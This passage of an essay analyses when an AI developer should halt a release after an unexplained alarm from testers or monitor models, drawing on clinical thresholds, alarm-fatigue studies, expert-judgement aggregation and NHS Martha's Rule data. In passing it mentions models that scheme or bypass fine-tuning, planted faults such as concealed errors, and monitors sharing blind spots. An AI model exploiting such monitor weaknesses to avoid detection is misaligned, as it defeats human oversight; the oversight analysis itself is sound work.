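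Doctors have long used a rule of this kind. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by the benefits and harms of treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they added two thresholds for cases where an imperfect test is available. The doctor rules out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. A halt to investigate is like the test, so it makes most sense when the probability of a fault is intermediate. When a fault is almost certain, the company should withdraw the system without waiting to learn the cause.

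Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a similar rule for AI releases. A developer should deploy a model if the odds that it is unsafe are no greater than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of an unsafe deployment. In the example, Kaur's rule gives a factor of about five instead of six because it counts the delay as a cost only when the model is safe. More importantly, it has no term for *d*, which matters here because an unexplained alarm gives engineers no stated problem to look for, so they may well miss the fault.

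### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 40%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a halt that is certain to find the fault.

| Input changed | New value | Harm averted must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 |
| Base rate | 5% | 2 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 51 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 501 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 11 |
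| Hit rate | 80% | 3.5 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 2.2 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 26 |
| Chance that the halt finds the fault | 50% | 12 |
| Chance that the halt finds the fault | 10% | 60 |

The base rate is the least known input and has the largest effect, because reasonable estimates of it could differ 100-fold or more. The hit rate matters much less, since even a tester who missed nothing would only bring the factor down to three. A company can plant faults to measure both of the tester's rates and *d*, which companies don't seem to publish. To measure *d*, it could give engineers a faulty system and an alarm with no explanation, and count how often they find the fault within a week.

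People tend to give false alarms too little weight when the danger is rare. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked 207 participants how much they would pay for a warning before deciding whether to spend $5 to avoid a possible $20 loss. If the chance of a loss is 10%, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate should lower the warning's value by 4.5 cents, and each extra point in the rate of missed losses by only 1.5 cents. When losses were unlikely, participants did not lower their offers enough to account for false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. A manager with the same habit would overvalue a tester who catches many faults by objecting to many releases.

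A company can also use the rule to find the highest false-alarm rate it should accept. *RESCUE* (2026) does this for monitors that stop a robot mid-task. It compares the cost saved by ending failing attempts early with the cost of interrupting attempts that would have succeeded. In the running example, suppose the harm averted is 20 times the cost of the halt and half of all halts find the fault. Acting on the tester's alarms is then better than ignoring them if her false-alarm rate is below 3.6%.

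*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes two ways to choose a threshold for monitor models. Engineers can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many faults as possible within it, or they can assign values to the benefits and harms and maximise the net benefit. A limit is simpler, but a round number such as 1% may not reflect the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a threshold should change as the stakes rise. The same uneasy feeling from the same tester might justify halting an agent that moves customers' money but not a chatbot that recommends films.

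### What a false alarm costs

If the invented company halts on every alarm, it will halt 24 times in 1,000 releases, and about 20 of those halts will be unnecessary. Each halt delays income and takes engineers away from other work. Users go without the release's improvements or, if the company withdraws a product, lose a service they may rely on. A halted update may also contain security fixes, so attackers can keep exploiting the old version while engineers investigate an unrelated concern, such as the new version's tone. The company can often avoid this by releasing the fixes separately.

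Outsiders can lose protection too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to withhold an AI system that anyone could otherwise download. The model penalizes each year of delay and includes three groups of defenders: those who get the system early through a selective release, those who find a substitute later, and those who have no access. The harm that accumulates before the release also counts against waiting.

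Customers may also move to a less careful rival. If the rival's product has a similar fault, the halt moves some of the harm elsewhere, so the company should reduce *H* as well as increase *C*. This argument is stronger against a halt of several months than against one of several days, when few customers would have time to switch. Companies have an incentive to overstate it because they bear much of the cost of a halt, while users suffer much of the harm from a fault. A company that counts only its own losses will halt too rarely.

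### Alarm fatigue and crying wolf

False alarms can also make people slower to act on later alarms. Ugarov and colleagues give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. Someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., which may have added to the death toll.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward required no action. In intensive care, nurses took an estimated 2.8 minutes to respond to the next potentially critical alarm if the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if it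 had produced 80 or more. On the ward, the estimates were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse with a very sick patient may respond slowly because she is busy. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster in the group with the most alarms (8.3 minutes against 9.8), but the slowest quarter of its responses took nearly an hour or more, compared with about 18 minutes or more in the other group.

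Staff can keep responding quickly if they know which alarms are serious. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra slowed the response to low-severity alarms by the same amount. The result favours grading alarms by severity, although confirming an alarm is not the same as treating the patient.

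An AI tester who objects to 24 releases in 1,000 raises too few alarms to exhaust managers, but they may stop believing her because five out of six of those alarms are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If a manager did the same with alarms that were true 17% of the time, the company would act on one alarm in six and halt only 7% of faulty releases instead of 40%. If the rule favours halting at a 17% chance that an alarm is true, the manager has reason to halt on every one of her alarms.

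Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas of the United States with a higher share of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. These residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates were unrelated to the local record. A manager who halts a launch because of a false alarm is much more likely to remember it than these residents are to remember a false tornado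 warning.

Giving a probability with the alarm seems to help. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Paying was worthwhile if the chance of a loss was above 75%. In rounds where they should have paid, students paid 22% of the time with no forecast, 62% with only advice to pay, and 88% when they saw the probability. False alarms discouraged both groups that received forecasts, but had a larger effect on the group that received only advice. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained to students how they had calculated the advice, and found little evidence that this could replace the probability. An overseer who can't give reasons can still give a probability, and these results suggest that doing so will help people keep taking her seriously.

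### Harm that cannot be undone

A company that can withdraw a release quickly has less to gain from halting it first. Suppose a fault would do harm worth 20 times the cost of a halt, and the halt has a 50% chance of finding it. In the running example, a halt is worthwhile if the harm exceeds 12 times the cost, so the company should halt. But if it could release the model, notice the fault and withdraw the model in time to prevent three-quarters of the harm, the remaining harm would be only five times the cost of a halt, too little to justify one.

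Some harm can't be reversed this way. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete other people's copies. An agent may destroy a customer's only records, and someone who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice may not recover. In such cases *H* includes nearly all the harm the fault would do.

Economists add that keeping a choice open can be valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies this idea to firms adopting AI, explains that a firm facing an irreversible investment and an uncertain return should usually demand more than a positive expected profit, because it may learn something by waiting. A company that halts a launch can still release the model next week, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Keeping the option open is valuable only if new information will arrive and could change the decision, so a halt during which nobody investigates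 delays the launch for almost none of this benefit. Each search that finds nothing also makes a fault less likely, so the company has to justify each extension separately.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as those from a break-in that a new security tool would have prevented. Fear of blame may also distort the decision to halt. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that observers later judged the 1976 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although no eruption followed, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and at two other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. Officials who fear blame may therefore evacuate more often than the expected harm warrants. In an AI company, the pressure may instead be against halting, because a delayed launch is more visible than the harm it prevented.

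The prospect of better tools is probably a weak reason for developers to release now and investigate later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related choice between doing a fixed period of safety research early or late in the development of more capable models. Early research is best if it is equally productive at either time and its results keep their value. Late research is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Findings about one release may go out of date quickly, but the company's tools are unlikely to improve much in the few weeks it might delay a launch.

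It can also make sense to wait for more evidence before halting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting suits harm that builds up slowly, such as mild flattery, but is reckless when a single failure could do most of the damage.

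### When nobody knows the base rate

A critic can object that these calculations are meaningless because nobody knows how often the most capable models have serious faults. Kaur describes the rates of harm in categories such as chemical and biological weapons as contested and largely unmeasured. Those are rates for a model's responses, but the rate of faulty releases is no better known. A company that has had no serious faults in 30 releases can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate of faulty releases is below about 10%.

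For a single decision, though, the company needs only its average estimate of the base rate. If it considers 0.1% and 1% equally likely, it should use 0.55%. With the running example's tester and a halt that is certain to find the fault, halting is then worthwhile if the harm exceeds about ten times the cost. This is much closer to the factor of 6 for the 1% rate than to the 51 for the 0.1% rate, so a company that takes the higher rate seriously cannot ignore it just because it is uncertain.

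The company can also calculate the lowest base rate at which the halt would be worth its cost. With the same tester and a 50% chance of finding the fault, that rate is about 1 in 180 if the harm is 20 times the cost, and about 1 in 980 if it is 100 times the cost. People who disagree about the true rate may still agree that it is above 1 in 980.

If one of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o had a serious fault, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate of serious faults runs from 0.5% to 72%. Five updates are too few for a useful estimate, but the whole interval is above 1 in 980. The interval is probably too high, since the case is well known only because the update was faulty. The calculation also treats the updates as independent, which successive updates to one model are not.

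This reply works for faults that have happened before and whose harm someone can roughly estimate, but not for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose one adviser puts the base rate at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million. No company will ever have enough releases to show which is right, and their estimates of the harm may differ just as widely. Planted faults don't help much either, since they show little about faults nobody has thought of.

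The alarm also becomes irrelevant when the estimated harm is very large. In the running example, the probability of a fault is still about 0.6% when the tester raises no alarm. With a 50% chance of finding the fault, a halt would then be worth its cost if the harm were more than about 325 times that cost. Her alarm therefore changes the decision only when the harm is between twelve and about 325 times the cost. Above that range, the company should investigate further even if she doesn't object, and below it, the company should release the model even if she does.

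A company should therefore write down its range for each input before any alarm, so that nobody can later choose numbers to suit a launch date. The company should halt if a halt is worth its cost across the whole range, and release if it is worth its cost nowhere in the range. If the answer varies within the range, the company should start with the cheapest halt that could reveal the fault, since a smaller *C* lowers the base rate needed to justify halting.

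## Combining the judgements of several overseers

The calculations so far involve one tester, but a company usually has several people and monitor models watching the same system, and they will often disagree. If none can give reasons, nobody can settle the disagreement by comparing arguments. *Structured expert judgement* is a family of methods for combining opinions by rules fixed in advance. Some of these methods also test the experts on questions with known answers, so an expert can earn influence without explaining her estimates.

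### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of this kind is the *classical model* of Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Besides the questions the analyst wants answered, the experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In an American public-health study, for example, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

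For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formulas for scoring her. The first measures how far her results are from those shares:

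*D* = 2*N* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *p* is the share of true values an interval should contain, and *s* is the share it did contain. An expert's *calibration* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least as large by chance.

An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also measures *informativeness*:

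informativeness = average over questions of the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

Here *r* is the width of an interval as a share of the range for that question, which extends slightly beyond all the experts' answers and the true value. Narrower ranges score higher, and halving the distance between an expert's lowest and highest numbers roughly doubles the score. An expert's weight is her calibration multiplied by her informativeness, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off.

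Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 84% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values were outside them, so C gets almost no weight. Calibration can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while informativeness differs by only a factor of a few, so calibration largely determines the weights.

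Most experts are poorly calibrated. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports results for 530 specialists who answered questions from their own fields. Only 140 of them would pass a conventional 5% test of the hypothesis that their probabilities were accurate.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

The early evidence for the model came from 45 studies, in which performance weights almost always beat equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises this comparison for scoring the results by the model's own measure, calibration times informativeness, and for testing the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

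*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) recounts how researchers disagreed about cross-validation tests of performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

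Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Each removal shifts weight towards whoever predicted the removed result less well. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a 50% chance of heads. If the analyst removes one tail, heads lead by one and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the removed tail only a 32% chance.

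Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the seed questions in each study to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. On questions not used to set the weights, performance-weighted combinations were somewhat less well calibrated than equally weighted ones (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54) but much more informative.

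The new tests answer the criticism about reused questions but not the one about the measure, and Cooke is an author of both tests. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a different measure to compare a rival Bayesian method against both equal weights and Cooke's model on the 45 early studies. It found a 99.9% probability that the rival is better than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it is better than Cooke's model. Cooke's model therefore performs nearly as well as the rival, even on a measure that was not designed for it.

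The weights for a particular panel can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the analyst held back. Cooke and colleagues say their results validate the method, not any one set of weights.

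Much of the benefit comes from asking experts how uncertain they are. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weight, and 1.65 times as large as weighting those ranges by each expert's performance. A company that has never scored its testers can therefore still gain by asking them for probabilities instead of a yes or no.

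### What Delphi and IDEA do to a lone dissenter

Other procedures rely more on exchange between the experts. In the *Delphi* method, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds and with the aim of reaching consensus. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. As Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, each expert first studies the problem alone and gives a private estimate. The group then sees the results and discusses them with a facilitator, after which each expert gives a second anonymous estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates, so the group need not agree.

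Suppose five testers put the chance of a serious fault in an update at 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 60%. The average is 14% and the median is 3%. If a halt is worthwhile above 10%, the company would halt if it used the average but not if it used the median, which gives the one alarm no weight. In a Delphi exercise, the dissenter then learns that all her colleagues are below 5%. Her estimate is anonymous, so she needn't fear a manager's displeasure, but she may still suspect that the other four know better. If she lowers her estimate to 20% and nobody else moves, the average falls to 6% and the company releases the update without anyone having learned anything new about it.

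IDEA gives her a better chance, because she can show her colleagues the conversations that made her uneasy before they make their second estimates. But the discussion also favours people who argue well, and an overseer who can't explain her alarm has few arguments to offer. A facilitator should therefore ask the others to look at those conversations before anyone debates whether she is right. The company should keep both sets of estimates but score each overseer on her first one, because the second partly reflects her colleagues' opinions.

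The way an analyst averages can also hide a disagreement. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts, one 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, the other 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but very unlikely according to both experts. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities. For the same reason, whoever decides on a launch should see all five estimates and not only the 14%.

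### Panels of language models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, ran a Delphi exercise with language models in place of all the human experts to estimate the probabilities of *defeaters*. These are recorded doubts that would undermine a claim in a safety case if they held. The panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. After each round, every copy received a summary of the answers. The exercise ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

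Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and, on these questions, better calibrated. Panel members also tended to disagree more on the questions the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

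The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters, or possible objections, in a published safety-case template on cyberattacks would hold. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 points, so the procedure is repeatable. But the panel consisted of 50 copies of one model with different job titles, which have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence of skill at judging safety arguments. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, whether or not those answers were right.

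*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) instead weights models by the probability they gave to the correct answers to seed questions. This simplified version of Cooke's approach heavily penalises confident mistakes and gives each model a separate weight for each subject. The weights made little difference when three strong models answered multiple-choice questions. With seven models of mixed quality on a harder test, the weighted panel got 87.8% right and a majority vote got 84.2%, but the best single model got 88.0%.

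The weights helped most when some members were generally reliable but not on the subject being tested. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics to a panel of three real models. A majority vote then answered 71.6% of the economics questions correctly, while the weighted panel answered 88.9% correctly. A company that combines monitor models should likewise keep a separate record of each model's reliability on each kind of fault. The experiment gives little evidence about unfamiliar faults, for which there are no seed questions.

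### Using planted faults as seed questions

Planted faults can serve as seed questions for overseers. Each overseer examines the same mix of faulty and sound versions and, before any discussion, estimates the probability that each version has a serious fault.

The weight given to a tester's judgement should depend on how well her probabilities separate faulty versions from sound ones. The likelihood ratio for each level of her estimates measures this directly. Calibration alone is not enough, because a tester who knows that a third of the versions are faulty could answer "33%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose between two versions.

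The planted faults also need to be varied. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines seed questions that share a cause, such as questions about the same economic indicator in several countries. A single misjudgement can make an expert wrong about all of them. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

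Calleo's figures apply to experts who give ranges, but alarms have the same problem. If twenty planted faults all make a chatbot flatter users, they mostly test whether an overseer notices flattery. A smaller set that includes flattery, skipped steps, concealed errors and misuse of permissions would reveal more about her.

Even a varied set of 60 versions will rarely be enough to rank two similarly good overseers. A company could start by giving equal weight to every overseer who has clearly done better than guessing, and change the weights only when their records differ widely. It should not copy the cut-off in Cooke's model, which often gives good experts no weight because the others already cover what they know. That is reasonable for estimating a quantity, but an overseer who usually makes the same judgements as her colleagues may be the only one to notice a new kind of fault.

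### One alarm or two

The simplest way to combine alarms is to count them. Suppose five overseers judge every release independently, each with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. All five miss a faulty release with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%, so at least one objects 92% of the time. At least one objects to a sound release with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The table applies different rules to 1,000 releases, ten of them faulty.

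| Halt when | Faulty releases halted | Sound releases halted | Faults caught | Unnecessary halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen overseer objects | 40% | 2% | 4 | 20 |
| Any of the five objects | 92% | 9.6% | 9.2 | 95 |
| At least two object | 66% | 0.4% | 6.6 | 4 |
| At least three object | 32% | 0.008% | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Requiring two alarms is better in both respects than relying on one overseer. A majority vote misses two-thirds of the faults, because each overseer catches only 40% of them and usually too few notice the same fault to form a majority.

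Whether to halt after one alarm or require two depends on the stakes. The one-alarm rule catches 2.6 more faults but requires about 94 more halts. Under the halting formula, each extra fault caught must therefore avert at least 36 times the loss caused by a halt, even assuming that halts always find the fault. When exactly one of the five overseers raises an alarm, the chance of a fault is only 2.8%, compared with 17% when an overseer working alone raises one. The chance is lower because each colleague's silence multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.6/0.98, or 0.61, so four silences offset most of the evidence from the alarm.

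But overseers' silence is evidence against a fault only if they had a chance to notice it. If four testers held short conversations with an agent and the fifth, who raised the alarm, watched it work for eight hours, the other four's silence is almost no evidence against her alarm, and the chance of a fault is still 17%. A company should therefore record what each overseer examined, and must not average an alarm from someone with a good record with the silence of overseers who didn't look where she did.

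It can then ask a second overseer to examine the same material, without telling her that anyone has objected. If she also objects, the chance of a fault rises from 17% to 80%. If she does not, it falls only to 11%, because she would miss most faults. A second opinion is therefore much more useful for confirming an alarm than for dismissing it.

### When overseers are not independent

All these figures assume that the overseers' errors are independent. If the five overseers always reached the same verdict, any voting rule would give the same result as a single overseer. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which they all reach the same verdict on a randomly chosen half of the releases and judge the other half independently. Each cell gives the share of faulty releases halted, followed by the share of sound releases halted.

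| Halt when | Independent | Shared verdict half the time | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five objects | 92%, 9.6% | 66%, 5.8% | 40%, 2% |
| At least two object | 66%, 0.4% | 53%, 1.2% | 40%, 2% |
| At least three object | 32%, 0.008% | 36%, 1.0% | 40%, 2% |

In the intermediate case, the two-alarm rule halts three times as many sound releases as it would if the overseers' judgements were independent. When at least two overseers object, the chance of a fault is 31%, compared with 64% if their judgements were independent.

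Overseers don't have to communicate to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all faults are conspicuous and each overseer catches 80% of those, while the other half are so well hidden that nobody catches any. Each overseer still has a hit rate of 40%, but at least one of the five overseers objects to only 50% of faulty releases, instead of the 92% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot would hardly raise that figure. Monitor models built from the same base model could share a blind spot like this, and so could testers who learned the job from the same person.

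Shared information has a similar effect, for example when all five testers have read the same customer complaint. Conversation can have this effect within minutes. When one tester says a model feels off, some of the others will start to see it too, and others may keep quiet because a respected colleague was unconcerned. Two independent alarms multiply the odds of a fault by 400, but if the second only repeats the first, the factor stays at 20.

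Cooke and colleagues mention research on earlier expert panels in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. Those experts came from many fields and estimated quantities, so the finding may not apply to a small team of testers or a group of related models. Zheng and Zhang did not measure whether their models made the same mistakes.

Planted faults can directly test whether two overseers make mistakes independently. If each misses 60% of the faults, independent overseers should both miss the same 36%. If they both miss the same 48%, they agree about as often as the overseers in the intermediate case, and if the figure is nearly 60%, the second catches almost nothing that the first misses. Shared false alarms are harder to measure, because two independent overseers would both object to only one sound version in 2,500. A company can make independence more likely by choosing overseers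 who differ in background, evidence and method, such as a long-serving tester, a newcomer, a probe and another developer's model.

### The unilateralist's curse

If any one overseer can halt a launch, the most worried one decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the opposite case, in which any one member of a group can go ahead with something that affects everyone. Each member estimates the project's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single member wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so 58% of the time. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate in a group tends to be too high.

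Bostrom and colleagues say that the same problem arises in reverse when each member of a group has a veto, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council do over resolutions. The one-alarm rule gives each overseer a veto, so five careful overseers halt 9.6% of sound releases although each objects to only 2%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, advises that if many people could each block a project, each should raise her own estimate of its benefits.

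That advice would do harm if overseers followed it. If each one stays quiet about a mild concern because four others could also object, the company can no longer tell whether her silence means she has no concern, and a concern that all five share may never come up. If the company also requires two alarms, it corrects for the same problem twice. A better remedy is to separate the report from the decision. Each overseer states her own probability without adjusting for the others, and the company applies a rule that accounts for the number of overseers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), has a slogan for this kind of arrangement, "comply in action, defy in thought".

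A veto on a launch also differs from the model in that the company can review and reverse it. The curse is a strong argument against letting any one overseer permanently cancel a release, but a weak one against letting her trigger a few hours of investigation. Even for irreversible actions, the case for conformity is disputed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

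The original form of the curse applies to launching. If any of several product heads can release a model, or any of several companies can release a similar one, the most optimistic of them determines when the public is exposed to it. Armstrong considers the curse most important for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm, where society has few other safeguards, and he names future AI as an example of all three. In such cases, requiring two overseers to agree to a halt but only one executive to approve a launch makes the more dangerous kind of mistake easier to make.

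## Choosing what an alarm may stop, and for how long

Most halts an overseer's alarm could trigger fall between a pause of a few hours to investigate and the permanent cancellation of a product. Hospitals, factories and airlines let people interrupt important work because they are worried, but their rules limit what the interruption does.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after going into an English hospital with a pancreatic injury. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier. The National Health Service (NHS) then introduced a scheme, described in NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, that lets patients, relatives and staff phone for a rapid review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

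NHS England's core standards for the scheme require a prompt review involving a clinician who is not directly responsible for the patient's care, and someone must tell the caller the outcome. The standards do not require evidence from the caller, so a worry is enough to get another clinician involved. However, the caller cannot order a treatment or a transfer to intensive care, and clinicians decide what to do on medical grounds.

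NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls since September 2024, of which 32% concerned acute deterioration. The share was 60% for calls from staff, 29% for calls from families and 20% for calls from patients, but staff made only 14% of all calls. Families made 65% of the calls that concerned deterioration, so a scheme open only to professionals would have missed most of them.

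Hospitals also calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers escalation. Staff recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026, and 81% of those scores were too low to trigger escalation. Even so, 69% of the calls with these low scores led to a change in care. Of these low-score calls, 14% led to the patient moving to more intensive or specialist care, and 55% led to another change, such as a scan or a new drug.

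The 81% shows that worried people often call about patients whose scores look acceptable, much as a tester might object to a model that has passed its evaluations. It does not mean that the score misses four-fifths of deteriorating patients, because a patient with a high score should already be getting attention, so relatives have less reason to phone.

The data cannot show how much good the calls did. NHS England publishes the data as management information and advises caution in interpreting them. There is no comparison group, so some patients might have received the same care without a call, and a scan counts as a change in care even if it found nothing. The report does not count patients who deteriorated without anyone calling, so it gives no hit rate. Many callers could probably say what worried them, so not all the calls were unexplained alarms. A national evaluation has begun, and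 NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* still lists as unanswered whether the scheme reduces deterioration across all groups.

### What happens as more people call

By July 2026 the total had passed 19,000 calls, with a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The overall percentages have barely changed. In NHS England's figures to May 2026, 31% of calls concerned deterioration, and the score would not have triggered escalation in 82% of those.

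The share of calls about deterioration has fallen, which these running totals don't show. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one report with another, but the March report alone contains enough detail to show the fall. Deterioration accounted for 46% of calls in the first nine months and 26% in the next ten. The average number of calls a month roughly doubled, from 468 to 927, while the number about deterioration rose only from 217 to 239. NHS England revised its outcome categories in June 2025, just when the share fell, so different recording may explain some of the fall. But an anonymous outreach nurse describes the same trend in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). The nurse's hospital had run a similar service for years with five to ten calls a month, and wider publicity then brought more calls about complaints and waiting times.

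Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern deterioration, 37% were still useful because they raised a different clinical problem, such as a delayed investigation or a mistake with medication. Reviewers of an AI system may likewise find a minor fault while looking for a serious one. A company should record minor faults separately, so that they don't make a reviewer look better at detecting serious faults than she is.

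The workload is small because calls are rare. In March 2026, hospitals received about one call for every 1,270 admissions, or five or six calls at each reporting hospital site. A trial in the emergency departments of seven NHS trusts received 69 calls in about six months, and Healthcare Today reports that it needed no extra clinical staff. A hospital with a similar scheme says on the Patient Safety Commissioner's website that it saw one or two patients a week through it. Only one colleague there explicitly objected that the scheme undermined the treating team.

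An AI company could therefore let every employee, contractor and outside tester request an independent review, but not every user. If one ChatGPT user in 1,270 had asked for a review each week in April 2025, OpenAI would have received almost 400,000 requests a week. A company would do better to treat users' complaints like a monitor's flags, with engineers sampling them and comparing their number with the normal rate.

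### When a nurse's worry calls an emergency team

A hospital can also let a nurse's worry trigger a much faster response. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 calls to the rapid response team of a large private hospital in São Paulo, where an intensive care doctor is expected to reach the patient within five minutes. Nurses' worry alone prompted 1,263 of the calls, abnormal vital signs alone prompted 1,574, and the other 1,797 involved both.
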